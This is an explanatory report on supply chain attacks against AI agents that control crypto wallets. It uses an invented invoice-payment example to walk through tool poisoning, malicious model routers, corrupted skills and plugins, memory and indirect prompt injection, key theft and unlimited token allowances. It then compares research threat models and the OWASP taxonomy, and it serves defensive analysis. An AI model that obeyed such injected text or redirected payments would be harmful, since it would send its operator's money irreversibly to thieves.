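# Supply chain attacks that redirect AI agents, with a focus on agents that hold crypto wallets

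## How an agent with a wallet works, and who supplies its parts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The operator, meaning the person or firm that runs the agent, typically rents the model from one company, downloads the surrounding software from another, adds tools and instructions written by strangers, and lets the agent read web pages and messages that anyone can write. Each of these is an upstream component, meaning something that a party other than the operator supplies or can change. A supply chain attack reaches its victim through a corrupted upstream component. The attack can change what an agent does with the powers its operator gave it. If those powers include a cryptocurrency wallet, the agent may pay the wrong party, and such payments are usually irreversible.

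Supply chain attacks are older than agents. Most programs consist largely of packages, bundles of other people's code that developers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). An attacker who takes over a package author's account, or publishes a package under a name close to a popular one, gets hostile code into every program that installs it. That code runs with the permissions of whoever installed it, sometimes before anyone has used the package, because common package managers let packages run code during installation. Defenders can lock versions, check signatures and scan code because the list of packages is finite and mostly settled before the program goes into service. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on running agents, contrast this with an agent's dependencies. An agent picks up documents, data and tools while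 it works, partly on the model's judgement of what looks relevant, so nobody can list them all in advance. The difference is large but one of degree, since plenty of ordinary programs fetch the newest version of a package at every build.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and most agents follow the same pattern. The software first assembles a prompt, the text the model receives. It contains the user's request, standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and a note on the working environment. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which names a function the agent can use, such as "send tokens" or "get price", and supplies its arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs the function, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the longer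 prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. The prompt for the user's next request includes the earlier exchange.

The model only produces text, and the software around it acts on that text. Anyone who can rewrite the text before the software reads it therefore controls the action as fully as the model does. The request, the tool descriptions, the contents of files and the results of earlier calls all reach the model as one sequence of text. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but a model can fail to follow the label. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in the agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

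### Who can change what, and when

| Upstream component | What it contributes | Who can change it | When a change can arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The choice of each action | The company that trains or hosts it; for a downloadable model, whoever publishes the files | Before installation; by an update |
| Model router | Transport of prompts and answers | The router's operator and the authors of its software | While the agent runs, at any request |
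| Tools and MCP servers | Tool descriptions, code and results | The server's author or host | Before installation; by an update; while the agent runs |
| Skills | Written procedures, often with code | The skill's author; the market that distributes it | Before installation; by an update |
| Instruction files | Standing orders and rules | The operator; the author of a copied template or project; any program that can write to the disk | Before installation; by an update; while the agent runs |
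| Software packages | The loop itself, plugins, wallet code | Their authors, and the authors of the packages they depend on | Before installation; by an update; while the agent runs, if it installs packages itself |
| Memory | Past conversations and stored facts | Anyone whose messages the agent keeps; anyone with access to the database | While the agent runs |
| External data | Web pages, invoices, prices | Whoever publishes or sends it | While the agent runs |

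A model router is a service between the agent and the model's provider that forwards requests and returns answers. Codex, for example, lets its user send prompts to an address that does not belong to the provider. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), coding agents now commonly reach models through third-party routers, which developers use to manage access keys in one place and to spread the load. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the router checks the client's credential, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request and relays the answer. Ordinary connection encryption does not protect the exchange from the router, because one encrypted connection ends there and another begins. The agent cannot tell the provider's answer from a substitute. Operators who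 run routing software on their own machines remove the outside company from the path but still depend on the people who wrote the software. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Tencent, points out that a compromise of a widely used gateway library can put malicious code in the path of every request.

Tools often come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. In the July 2026 version of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition contains a name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments the tool accepts, and may include annotations about the tool's behaviour. The description goes into the prompt so that the model can decide when to call the tool. The server's author therefore writes part of what the model reads, and Yang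 and colleagues at Tencent observe that the model treats that part as trusted context. Tool poisoning exploits this trust by hiding hostile instructions or behaviour in a tool's description, output or code.

The same specification lets the set of tools change over time. It says that servers that support change notices should send them and that a human should always be able to refuse a call, but neither is required, and a hostile server can ignore the rules anyway. Clients (the programs on the agent's side) must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A post on annotations by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. According to the same post, most clients trust any server the user has installed and draw no further distinctions. A user who approved a price tool in March may therefore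 be running a different one in June under the same approval. The agent's own restrictions may not cover such tools either. Codex limits what its built-in command tool can reach, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers run outside that restriction and have to provide their own safeguards.

A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent a task. Its text can do damage even if its code is harmless, because the agent follows the text. Instruction files do a similar job for a whole project or agent. They are often the operator's own, but a folder copied from someone else brings its instruction files along. Codex gathers such instructions from several sources and joins them into one message. Strangers may also be able to add to an agent's memory, its stored history, just by talking to it. Memory injection means putting false or hostile content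 in that history, where the agent will later trust it.

### Keys, signatures and settlement

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central bookkeeper. Each account has an address, which is a long string of characters. An ordinary account also has a private key, which is a very large secret number. A wallet is the software or hardware that holds this key and signs transactions with it. The money exists only as entries in the ledger.

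To make a payment, the wallet writes a transaction and computes a signature from the transaction and the private key. Only a holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it against the sender's address. Changing any part of the transaction afterwards makes the signature invalid. The network's computers check the signature and the balance, then add the transaction to the ledger. The payment is settled when the ledger entry counts as final.

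A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it. USDC, a token that its issuer redeems for US dollars, uses a smart contract to record how much each address holds. To pay someone 100 USDC, a wallet signs a transaction that calls the contract's transfer function with the recipient's address and the amount. The contract checks that the sender holds enough, but neither it nor the network checks whether the recipient is the right supplier or whether there was ever an invoice. Unless another contract makes these checks, they have to happen before the wallet signs. In an agent, that means in the prompt, the model's choice or the code around them.

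### ElizaOS, a framework for crypto agents

ElizaOS is an open-source framework that developers use to build agents for trading, making payments and posting on social media. *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the framework's developers, describes its parts. A character file sets out the agent's personality, knowledge, choice of model and capabilities, and so serves as an instruction file. Providers, which are pieces of software rather than companies, feed current data such as market prices and wallet details into the prompt. Actions carry out tasks such as placing a buy order. Evaluators extract facts from conversations for long-term memory. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the assets that ElizaOS bots managed at more than $25 million, and reports that an agent's memory is shared across all the platforms where it talks to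 people.

According to elizaOS's *Plugins Overview*, every capability beyond the core is a plugin, which the software loads from npm or a local folder. The available plugins include connections to model companies and to OpenRouter, a model router, as well as MCP servers, skills and wallets. A single ElizaOS agent can therefore contain every kind of component in the table. Some plugins also turn on automatically. elizaOS's *EVM Plugin* explains that the wallet plugin for Ethereum and compatible blockchains does so once the operator enters an access key for Alchemy, a company that connects programs to blockchains.

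### Paying one invoice

The elizaOS documentation includes a sample request, in everyday English, to transfer 100 USDC to a named account. Suppose a small firm tells its agent to pay a supplier 100 USDC if the invoice matches the order. That condition is part of the agent's business logic, the rules that govern what it may do, for whom, in what amount and under what conditions. The invoice handling is invented, but the transfer follows the code in elizaOS's *Developer Guide*.

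1. The software assembles the prompt from the request, the character file, the tool descriptions, a skill for handling invoices and some stored memories. The authors of the tools and the skill wrote parts of this text, and so, perhaps, did anyone who has chatted with the agent.
2. The model chooses to fetch the invoice. The prompt travels through the router to the model's provider, and the tool call comes back the same way. The provider decides which model answers, and the router's operator can alter the traffic in both directions, here and at every later choice.
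3. An MCP server belonging to an invoicing service returns the invoice. The service controls what the agent receives, and whoever sent the invoice wrote its contents, including any payment address on it.
4. Another tool fetches the order from the firm's own database. The record is internal, but the code that reads it comes from a package.
5. The model compares the two documents. What counts as a match depends on the wording of the skill and the character file, and on how the model reads them.
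6. The plugin gives the model the recent messages and the wallet's details and asks it to extract the amount, recipient, token and blockchain. Any address that appears in those messages is a candidate for the recipient.
7. The plugin's code checks that the recipient has the form of a valid address, which catches a garbled address but lets a thief's well-formed one through. It then looks up the token's contract. For USDC on Ethereum the address stands in the plugin's own code, while for a less common token the plugin consults a list from LiFi, an outside service. The wallet signs. The authors of the plugin, and of every package it depends on, control all of this.
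8. The signed transaction goes to the network through an RPC endpoint, a server that links programs to a blockchain and that an outside company often runs. The company could report a false balance or hold the transaction back. It could not change the recipient, because the signature would no longer fit.
9. The agent reports the payment and stores the exchange in memory. The plugin builds its confirmation from the same values it used for the transfer, so a wrong recipient appears there as a normal payment.

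Very little in this sequence checks whether the firm intended the payment. The documented code for a transfer confirms that a wallet is configured and the address is well formed. elizaOS warns that the plugin sets no spending limits and that any action the model selects will execute, and it advises operators to configure the character carefully. So unless the operator adds a check in code, the rule about invoices and orders exists only as text that the model reads.

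### Redirection and key theft

Redirection means making an agent use its legitimate authority for the attacker's ends. Security engineers have long called a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority, and Yang and colleagues apply the term to agents in *SoK*. In the invoice example, redirection can take three forms.

The attacker can change the steps. A corrupted skill might tell the agent to make a small extra transfer before each payment, or to skip checking the invoice against the order. The attacker can also keep the steps and change their arguments, so that the agent reads the right invoice, finds that it matches the order, and sends 100 USDC to the wrong address. A malicious router could cause this by altering the tool call on its way back to the agent, and so could a false memory that the supplier has moved to a new account.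 Finally, the attacker can change the rule itself, so that an invoice "matches the order" if it names an approved supplier, and add a supplier to the approved list.

The three overlap, since a changed rule eventually produces a changed step or argument, but they need different checks. A program that compares each recipient with the firm's records will catch a swapped address, unless the attacker can also edit the records. It will not catch an extra payment to a genuine supplier. A changed rule is probably the hardest to notice, because every payment made under it follows the new version, and the payments continue until someone rereads the rule.

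Key theft means copying the secret that controls a wallet. In the quickstart guide from Base, an Ethereum-compatible network, developers put their credentials for the wallet service and the model in one configuration file. A hostile package running on the same machine with the developer's permissions could read such a file and send its contents to a thief. A thief who gets a wallet's private key this way can sign transactions on their own computer, where the agent's rules don't apply. Switching off the agent stops the payments in a redirection attack, because the agent makes them, but it doesn't stop a thief who has the key. The owner has to move the remaining funds to a new key before the thief takes them.

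A defense against key theft may not stop an attacker from redirecting the agent. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the model, which Patlan and colleagues say prevents the keys from leaking through it. They also found that this isolation doesn't stop someone from deceiving the model into calling the wallet plugin when it should not. Other code may still be able to get the key, even if the model can't. In the developer guide, the transfer action gets the key through an ordinary settings request to the core software. The guide's other actions have the same access to that core, so a corrupted plugin might well be able to make the same request. One bad component could then steal the key, redirect the agent, or do both.

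Both attacks appear on the ledger as a validly signed transfer out of the wallet. To tell them apart, an investigator needs records from the agent's side, especially the prompts it sent, the answers it received and the tool calls its software ran.

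## Threat models of the agent supply chain

A threat model describes what an attacker can reach, what the attacker wants and what the defender assumes. Researchers have written several for AI agents since 2025, and these models differ in scope. In the earlier example, a small firm's agent pays a supplier 100 USDC if the invoice matches the order. Some ways of redirecting that payment fit one threat model exactly but fall outside another.

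### Attacks on the context

The simplest formal account comes from Patlan and colleagues. At each step the agent has a context, which they write as

c = (p, d, k, h)

Here p is the user's prompt, d is external data such as a web service's response, k is fixed knowledge, and h is the history of interactions. A decision function M takes the context and assigns a probability to every sequence of actions available to the agent. The agent carries out the most probable sequence. Its actions change the context for the next step because they add to the history and may bring in new data.

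An attacker inserts hostile content, δ, into one or more parts of the context, which turns c into c* = c ⊕ δ. The aim is to make a chosen sequence of actions probable under c* even though it was not legitimate under c. Patlan and colleagues limit the size of δ, but this does little to protect payments, since a blockchain address is only a few dozen characters long. It matters more that they judge legitimacy against the original context. A program that checks a payment against the current context may find nothing wrong, because the attacker has already edited the information it checks against.

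In the invoice payment, a change to each part would look like this:

- **Prompt (p).** Someone who can send the agent requests asks it to pay the 100 USDC to a different address. This is direct prompt injection, and it needs a channel from which the agent accepts requests.
- **External data (d).** The invoice contains a sentence addressed to the agent, telling it that the supplier has a new account. This is indirect prompt injection. An invoice that simply prints the thief's address, with no instruction at all, also changes d. That is ordinary invoice fraud, and it works even on an agent that never mistakes data for an instruction.
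- **History (h).** The agent "remembers" that the supplier moved to a new account last month. An attacker with write access to the memory database can put the entry there directly. Without that access, the attacker can plant it in an earlier conversation that the agent stores.
- **Fixed knowledge (k).** The rule about what counts as a match changes, or the list of approved suppliers gains a name.

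Patlan and colleagues define attacks on p, d and h but none on k, presumably because k is supposed to stay fixed. That assumption is doubtful in a supply chain, because skills and instruction files are natural candidates for k, and strangers write and update many of them. It is also unclear where such files belong in the formula. When Patlan and colleagues apply their scheme to ElizaOS, they place the character file in the decision engine, so a corrupted character file would count as a change to M and not to the context. The payment goes to the wrong recipient in either case, but a defender who set out to protect "the context" could overlook the file.

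The formula shows how one attack turns into another. Each step builds on the last, so a message that enters through p or d on Monday is part of h by Friday. The attacker doesn't have to be present when the agent pays, and Friday's request and invoice can both look normal.

### Attacks after the model has answered

In this account, an action happens once the agent picks it. In a working agent, the language model's choice goes through two more stages before it reaches the ledger: the model's answer travels back to the agent, often through a router, and then a tool's code turns the call into a transaction. Patlan and colleagues name the model and the set of available actions as possible targets, but they formalize only attacks on the context.

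Let R be what the return path does to the model's answer, and T what the tool's code does with the call it receives. If the model chooses action a, the firm gets T(R(a)). The context formula in effect assumes that R changes nothing and that T matches the tool's description.

When an invoice is genuine and the model correctly calls for a payment to the supplier, a malicious router can still change the recipient. Even if the router is not compromised, a corrupted wallet plugin can accept the right recipient and sign a transfer to someone else. Making the model better at resisting hostile text would not prevent either attack, because the context contains no hostile text and the model's call is correct. A corrupted tool can also put false information into the context afterwards, because its result goes into the next prompt. For example, the plugin that stole the payment can report that the supplier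 received it.

*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a measure called privilege-escalation distance, which helps to compare these starting points. It is the fewest steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action in a graph of the agent's stages. Text on an invoice is four steps from a signed transfer, because it has to enter the prompt, shape the model's answer, become a tool call and then become the transfer. A router that substitutes its own answer is two steps away, and a corrupted wallet plugin is one.

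Dehghantanha and Homayoun interpret a greater distance as more barriers. That is true only if the stages contain barriers, and most stages in the transfer code that elizaOS documents don't. The distance also depends on what the defender lists as untrusted. If the firm trusts its router and plugins without examining them, the measured distance is four, and the graph omits the two shortest routes to its money.

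### Data and tools that arrive at run time

*Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers much of what the context formula leaves out about tools. It is a workshop paper that organizes earlier studies and reports no new experiments. The attacker it considers publishes material for agents to find, such as web pages, documents and tools, and never touches the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers), the system prompt or the hosting.

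Attacks on data are transient or persistent, depending on how long the effect lasts. A transient attack ends when the session does. It might be an instruction on a web page, or a long run of invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, which the model then imitates. A persistent attack survives in a knowledge base or in long-term memory and can affect sessions that begin much later. Restarting the agent removes a transient attack, but a persistent one stays until somebody finds the entry and deletes it. The same text can be either kind, depending on whether the agent stores it. A hostile invoice misdirects one payment, but if the agent stores the new account number, every later payment to that supplier is misdirected too.

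Tool use has three phases in their scheme. In discovery, the agent goes from an intention to the name of a tool. In implementation, the software loads the code behind that name. In invocation, it runs the code with particular arguments and credentials, which Jiang and colleagues write as

Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

In their notation, T is the tool, θ the arguments, C the available credentials and resources, o the output and Δ the side effects. For a payment, Δ is the transfer and o is the confirmation message. Separating the two is useful because a malicious tool can return any message, whatever transfer it makes.

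An attack on discovery gets the agent to choose the wrong tool. Language models sometimes invent package names, and the same invented names recur across models and prompts, so an attacker can register a likely one in advance. An attacker can also write a tool description that matches common requests so closely that it outranks the genuine tool. The firm's agent could pick up an attacker's converter this way when it searches for a tool to convert an invoice from euros.

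An attack on implementation corrupts a tool's code without changing which tool the agent chooses. The tool may work normally until a particular trigger appears, or one of its dependencies may be malicious. Jiang and colleagues point out that agents routinely install packages to finish a task, without treating the installation as a security matter.

An attack on tool invocation can work even if the tool itself is not corrupted. The agent may use a permission that the request did not call for, or hostile text may influence an argument the agent passes to the tool, such as the recipient of a transfer.

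Jiang and colleagues also list four conditions for using a tool safely. The name must refer to the intended program, the tool must suit the user's intention, the execution must stay within the least authority the task needs, and the loaded code must match the authenticated code. Signatures and hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents) can check the name and the code, and permissions can limit the authority. There is no comparable mechanical test for whether a tool suits the user's intention. A redirected payment can also meet all four conditions. The firm's genuine wallet plugin, with authenticated code and permission to send 100 USDC, is the right tool for the payment, but it will send the money to whatever address it receives. Jiang and colleagues treat this separately, as a failure to constrain the tool's arguments.

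The paper finally joins the data side to the tool side. One agent reads hostile text that makes it write a copy somewhere. Another agent finds the copy, follows it and copies it again. The paper calls this the Viral Agent Loop and cites Morris II, an experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which a poisoned email got an email assistant to leak private information and pass the same text on to other assistants. In the firm's case, the agent might copy an instruction from an invoice into a shared supplier file that a customer's agent also reads. The loop stops unless agents can write where other agents read and those readers obey what they find.

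Jiang and colleagues conclude that patching code cannot stop such a worm and that only better reasoning in the model can. That seems too strong, because they also propose a defense that runs in code outside the model. The software would label untrusted input and block any action influenced by it, such as sending an email, until someone approves. This defense does not depend on the model recognizing the attack, though it may well be hard to build because, as they acknowledge, a model can lose the label when it paraphrases a text.

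Together, the context formula and the three tool phases cover most of the components from which the firm builds its agent. The exception is the return path. Jiang and colleagues assume that the hosting is intact and that the attacker works through what the agent retrieves, so their scheme also excludes a router that rewrites a correct answer. A threat model for an agent with a wallet has to add the return path separately.

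### What a proof about skills covers

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) focuses on one component, the skill. It presents SkillFortify, a program that examines skills before installation, and a set of theorems about what its verdict means.

Bhardwaj adapts a 1983 model by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, in which an adversary controls the whole network but cannot break the cryptography. In Bhardwaj's version, the attacker controls the route from a skill's author to its user. The attacker can intercept, insert, replace or suppress packages, write skills with false descriptions of what they do, and alter entries in a registry, but cannot forge signatures without the key. Bhardwaj also assumes a perfect sandbox, a restricted environment that no skill can escape unless somebody gives it the means.

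One theorem establishes that no attacker allowed by the formal setting is stronger than this one. The proof sketch matches each action another attacker might take to one of this attacker's powers, so the result depends on that list of actions being complete. The formalism treats a skill as a package with a name, a version, contents and a declaration of the access it needs. It does not cover how a language model will read the instructions inside.

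The central theorem concerns access to resources. Bhardwaj distinguishes eight types of resource (files, network, environment variables, command shell, other skills, clipboard, browser and database) and four levels of access to each (none, read, write and admin). A skill declares the levels it needs, and SkillFortify infers levels from the skill's contents. For example, a web address implies at least read access to the network, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. If no inferred level exceeds the declared one, the theorem guarantees that no execution of the skill will exceed the access it declared.

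The proof that a skill does only what it declares has two steps. The first is that the skill's actual behavior stays within the behavior SkillFortify infers, and the second is that the inferred behavior stays within what the skill declares. A computer can check the second step by simple comparison, so the guarantee depends on the first, which has narrower support than the theorem's wording suggests. Its lemma covers only behavior that matches a pattern SkillFortify detects. A skill that assembles a web address or a command while it runs may leave no such pattern, and Bhardwaj lists such skills as needing a different kind of analysis. The guarantee therefore holds only for the behavior that SkillFortify models.

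Another theorem states that a skill cannot exceed its declaration at run time if a sandbox checks every action against that declaration and the skill has no other source of authority. The theorem specifies a sandbox that has yet to be built, since the current version of SkillFortify only analyzes skills before they run.

SkillFortify also checks combinations of skills. It turns the choice of versions into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some set of versions satisfies every dependency, avoids every conflict and stays within the operator's limits on access. It then records a hash of each chosen skill in a lockfile, and the hash no longer matches if an author later changes the skill. That would catch a price tool whose code changed between March and June, provided the tool is a package on the operator's machine. The operator never receives the code of a tool on a remote MCP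 server, so only the tool's description can be hashed.

None of this prevents a skill from redirecting the invoice payment. A payment skill can accurately declare that it writes to the network and then name the wrong recipient. This stays within its declaration because the eight resources and four levels cannot express a recipient or an amount. A skill containing only plain sentences might not need any declared access. If one of those sentences tells the agent to accept any invoice from an approved supplier without checking the order, the business logic has changed, but the theorem still holds.

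Bhardwaj states that the theorem is about confinement and does not show that a skill is harmless. In a test on 540 generated skills, SkillFortify missed 20 of the 270 malicious ones, including all eight cases of dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the name of a firm's private one. Examining a skill's own contents could not reveal this attack, because it depends on another package having the same name.

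### Three taxonomies of the same payment

Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer a taxonomy of attacks on agents in general, which is useful mainly for making sure no category is forgotten. They distinguish five kinds of attacker, seven goals, eight points of entry and five typical paths through the system. The supply chain appears as a kind of attacker, a goal and a point of entry. They class supply chain compromise as a goal that enables other attacks and fraud as an outcome, so a thief who corrupts a plugin to steal a payment belongs under both.

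*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers only agents that handle money, mainly those that pay without asking a human each time. It examines pairs of layers, such as tools and settlement, and identifies 12 routes by which a compromise in one layer could cause harm in the other while bypassing the other's own defenses. Two of these routes match the distinction between attacks on the context and attacks after the model has answered. In "tool-to-reasoning", a tool feeds the agent false data, which leads it to a wrong decision. In "tool-to-transaction", the agent decides correctly but the tool changes the transaction. The paper recommends countering the first by checking where data came from and comparing sources, and the second by tying the final transaction to the original intention.

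The third taxonomy comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its list for agents, whose headings appear in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, includes "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" (ASI04) and has separate entries for memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI04 Explained*, a security vendor's guide, dates the list to 9 December 2025 and says ASI04 covers any third-party tool, data source, connector or run-time dependency that is compromised, malicious or impersonated. The guide's main example is an impersonated MCP server. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04*, a glossary entry from another vendor, adds prompt templates with hidden instructions and describes the category as extending the supply chain entry in OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications. Dehghantanha and Homayoun,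 who use that older list, note that it had no dedicated category for agent memory or messages between agents.

The table applies the three sets of definitions to the invoice payment.

| What goes wrong | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Mao and colleagues | OWASP's list for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on the invoice redirects the agent | Prompt and content | Prompt-to-transaction | Agent goal hijack |
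| A stored memory gives a false account | State and memory | Memory injection, under agent integrity | Memory and context poisoning |
| A corrupted wallet plugin swaps the recipient | Supply chain, or tool | Supply-to-integrity, or tool-to-transaction | Supply chain |
| A router rewrites the recipient in the model's answer | No exact entry; closest to a compromised service | No exact entry; closest to tool-to-transaction | Supply chain, if a router counts as a connector |

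Planting a false memory in an agent counts as a supply chain attack if memory is treated as an upstream component, but OWASP puts it in a separate category. Counts of supply chain attacks on agents can therefore differ even when they cover the same incidents.

A taxonomy shows that an attack is possible but not how often it happens. For each of 12 routes, Mao and colleagues separate direct support (an incident, a working demonstration or an experiment) from support they derived by combining other work, and they call three of the routes more speculative. For the corrupted supply chain, they list two sources of direct support, one of them a document they attribute to the Model Context Protocol itself. They also had two people independently classify a sample of 30 entries. On the 17 where both gave complete answers, agreement was high, with a kappa of about 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement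 and 0 no better than chance). This is evidence that people can apply the categories consistently.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade their sources from A, for peer-reviewed work with published materials or formal proofs, to D, for industry reports. An attack backed by an A-grade source is well demonstrated but could still be rare. Zealynx calls ASI04 the most empirically validated item on OWASP's list and cites at least eight entries in a public database of software flaws. These entries record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them.

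### How much of this is new?

Dehghantanha and Homayoun mainly argue that agents have a "qualitatively different" attack surface from earlier applications of language models. Jiang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between agents and traditional software. Much of the argument is that text can act as code, so a sentence on an invoice can cause a transfer even when no program has a flaw. Agents also load components while running, sometimes choosing them based on their descriptions. And because agents take each other's output as input, one deceived agent can mislead the next.

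Researchers often compare these threats to older ones. Patlan and colleagues liken direct prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a careless program runs them. Jiang and colleagues compare a manipulated argument to a web attack that gets a trusted server to send requests on the attacker's behalf, and they concede that the Viral Agent Loop is not in itself a new kind of attack. Bhardwaj writes that skill markets reproduce the trust problems of npm and PyPI, with more at stake because skills run with broad privileges. Patlan and colleagues present prompt injection as a special case of context manipulation, but context manipulation could equally be described as prompt injection through more channels. A skeptic could argue that the new terms make familiar attacks look unfamiliar, since a corrupted skill is a corrupted package and a poisoned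 memory is a saved prompt injection.

The skeptic is largely right about the mechanisms, but that doesn't settle the matter, because the old remedies work unevenly for agents. Sending the command and the user's data to the database separately dependably prevents SQL injection, because the database never reads the data as a command. A language model has no such separate channel, so this fix does not carry over to attacks on agents, even though they resemble SQL injection.

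Loading at run time is a weaker argument for novelty, because the operator can control it. A firm can fix the list of tools, lock their versions and forbid the agent to install anything, and Jiang and colleagues themselves recommend fixed lists of approved tools. The firm gives up some flexibility, but apart from the data the agent reads, its supply chain is then not much harder to list than an ordinary program's. Trust between agents also depends on the setup. An agent that pays invoices may have no reason to read other agents' messages, although the supplier may soon use an agent to write the invoices.

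The remaining problem is how to combine defenses. Locking and signing an invoicing tool doesn't protect an agent from hidden instructions in the invoices it delivers, because strangers write them. Training a language model to ignore such instructions doesn't stop a plugin or a router from changing the recipient after the model has chosen correctly. A firm that treats the threat only as dependency risk, or only as prompt injection, will probably defend one part of the payment well and leave the rest open.

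## What a blockchain wallet changes: larger losses and enforceable limits

Suppose one of these attacks works and the firm's agent sends 100 USDC to a thief. The total loss depends on whether anyone can recover the money and how much more the agent sends before somebody notices. Money sent from a blockchain wallet is harder to recover than a card payment, and a thief has more ways to take it. But a wallet can block payments above a set amount or to an unknown address, even if an attacker has deceived the model.

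### Final settlement, and who can still interfere

A cardholder who disputes a charge can get the card's bank to take the money back from the merchant's bank, often months after the purchase. Bank transfers are harder to undo. The sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but this often fails once the recipient has withdrawn it, and consumer protection laws often don't cover firms. If an attacker redirects an agent's payment, whether by card or transfer, a bank may well treat it as authorized because the firm gave the agent authority to pay.

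Blockchains have no dispute procedure, which is why, according to Patlan and colleagues, manipulating a crypto agent can cause an immediate and permanent loss. The exchange company Coinbase runs a service for x402, a protocol that programs use to pay for web resources. Coinbase tells its customers that payments under the protocol's two main schemes settle in about a second and are then irreversible. This protects sellers from fraudulent reversals but leaves buyers with the risk of paying the wrong party. A buyer can get a refund only if the recipient sends the money back in a new transfer.

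Some token issuers and exchanges can still block stolen funds. The issuers of USDC and USDT, the two largest dollar tokens, can block an address in the token's contract, which freezes the tokens there. The issuer has to learn of the theft and agree to act before the thief swaps the tokens for something that has no issuer, such as ether, Ethereum's own currency. A freeze also doesn't return the money by itself. Exchanges can block an account that receives stolen funds, and many have identified the customer, but a thief can avoid those exchanges or wait. These remedies have a fair chance of working in a large theft that investigators are following, but they probably won't help with a theft of 100 USDC.

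Two agents can also agree in advance to make a payment conditional. Mao and colleagues describe how the agent platform Virtuals Protocol does this. Its Agent Commerce Protocol holds the payment in escrow while an "evaluator" agent assesses the delivery, then releases the money or returns it. An attacker who corrupts the evaluator can release the money, so the escrow adds one more upstream component to attack. Some agents on the platform also transact without escrow or verification. The people proposing ERC-8183, an Ethereum standard for such escrow, reported more than $3 million in these transactions, though Mao and colleagues caution that nobody has audited the figure.

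### Keys, allowances and chained transactions

A bank knows who owns an account and can reset a stolen password, but the owner of an ordinary blockchain account has no such institution to turn to after a theft. The owner can't change the key, because the account's address derives from it. With some agent wallets, a company takes on part of the bank's role. According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, the guide to a wallet that agents operate by typed commands, the private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure and the agent logs in with a code sent by email. A thief who steals the login can request payments, but those requests must go through Coinbase's checks.

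Token allowances let a thief take money long after the hijack. ERC-20, the standard that most Ethereum tokens follow, lets a wallet's owner authorize another address, the spender, to move up to a stated amount of the owner's tokens. Exchange contracts need this permission to collect the tokens that a wallet is selling. The owner grants it in one transaction to the token's contract. The spender can then collect the tokens in one or more later transactions, none of which the owner signs. The standard sets no expiry date, so an allowance lasts until the spender uses it up or the owner cancels it. Many applications request an unlimited amount so that users don't have to approve again.

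A corrupted tool could therefore add a single approval to the agent's usual steps. The approval itself moves no tokens, so checking the balance or outgoing payments wouldn't reveal it. The thief can wait for the firm to refill the wallet, and removing the tool doesn't cancel the approval. Legitimate approvals are also a risk, because an attacker may later find a flaw in the approved contract.

Smart contracts can call one another, so one transaction can exchange a token, deposit the proceeds, borrow against them and send the loan elsewhere. Either every step takes effect or none does. This protects honest users from half-finished trades, but it also means no one can stop a bad sequence midway. A smart contract wallet that bundles calls can lose every token it holds through one signature, whereas a thief emptying a bank account often needs several transfers, and the bank has a chance to notice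 each one.

Most blockchains are also public. Anyone who knows an agent's address can look up what the wallet holds, when its owner refills it and which contracts it has approved. An attacker can use this to choose a wallet with 50,000 USDC over one with 50, and to time the theft. The attacker must first link the address to the agent, which is easy for any supplier the agent has paid.

Finally, the thief needs no bank account. Opening a bank account, or a merchant account to take card payments, requires identification, even if it is stolen or belongs to a hired helper. A blockchain address requires none, and a program can generate thousands in seconds. Posing as a business may not be much harder. The Bazaar, Coinbase's catalog of services that agents can pay through x402, has no registration form and lists a service after the service has received a successful payment. Coinbase tells buyers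 not to treat a listing as an endorsement. It also screens the payer and recipient of every payment it processes against sanctions lists and other signs of risk, but this kind of screening is less effective against new addresses because they have no history.

### Limits outside the model

Other text that an agent reads can override a rule in its prompt. A limit in code compares two numbers or looks up an address in a list, so the wording of an invoice can't change the result. How well the limit protects the wallet still depends on where the code runs and who can change it. Most of the details below come from wallet makers' manuals, which are good evidence of what a product is meant to refuse but weak evidence of how well it withstands attack.

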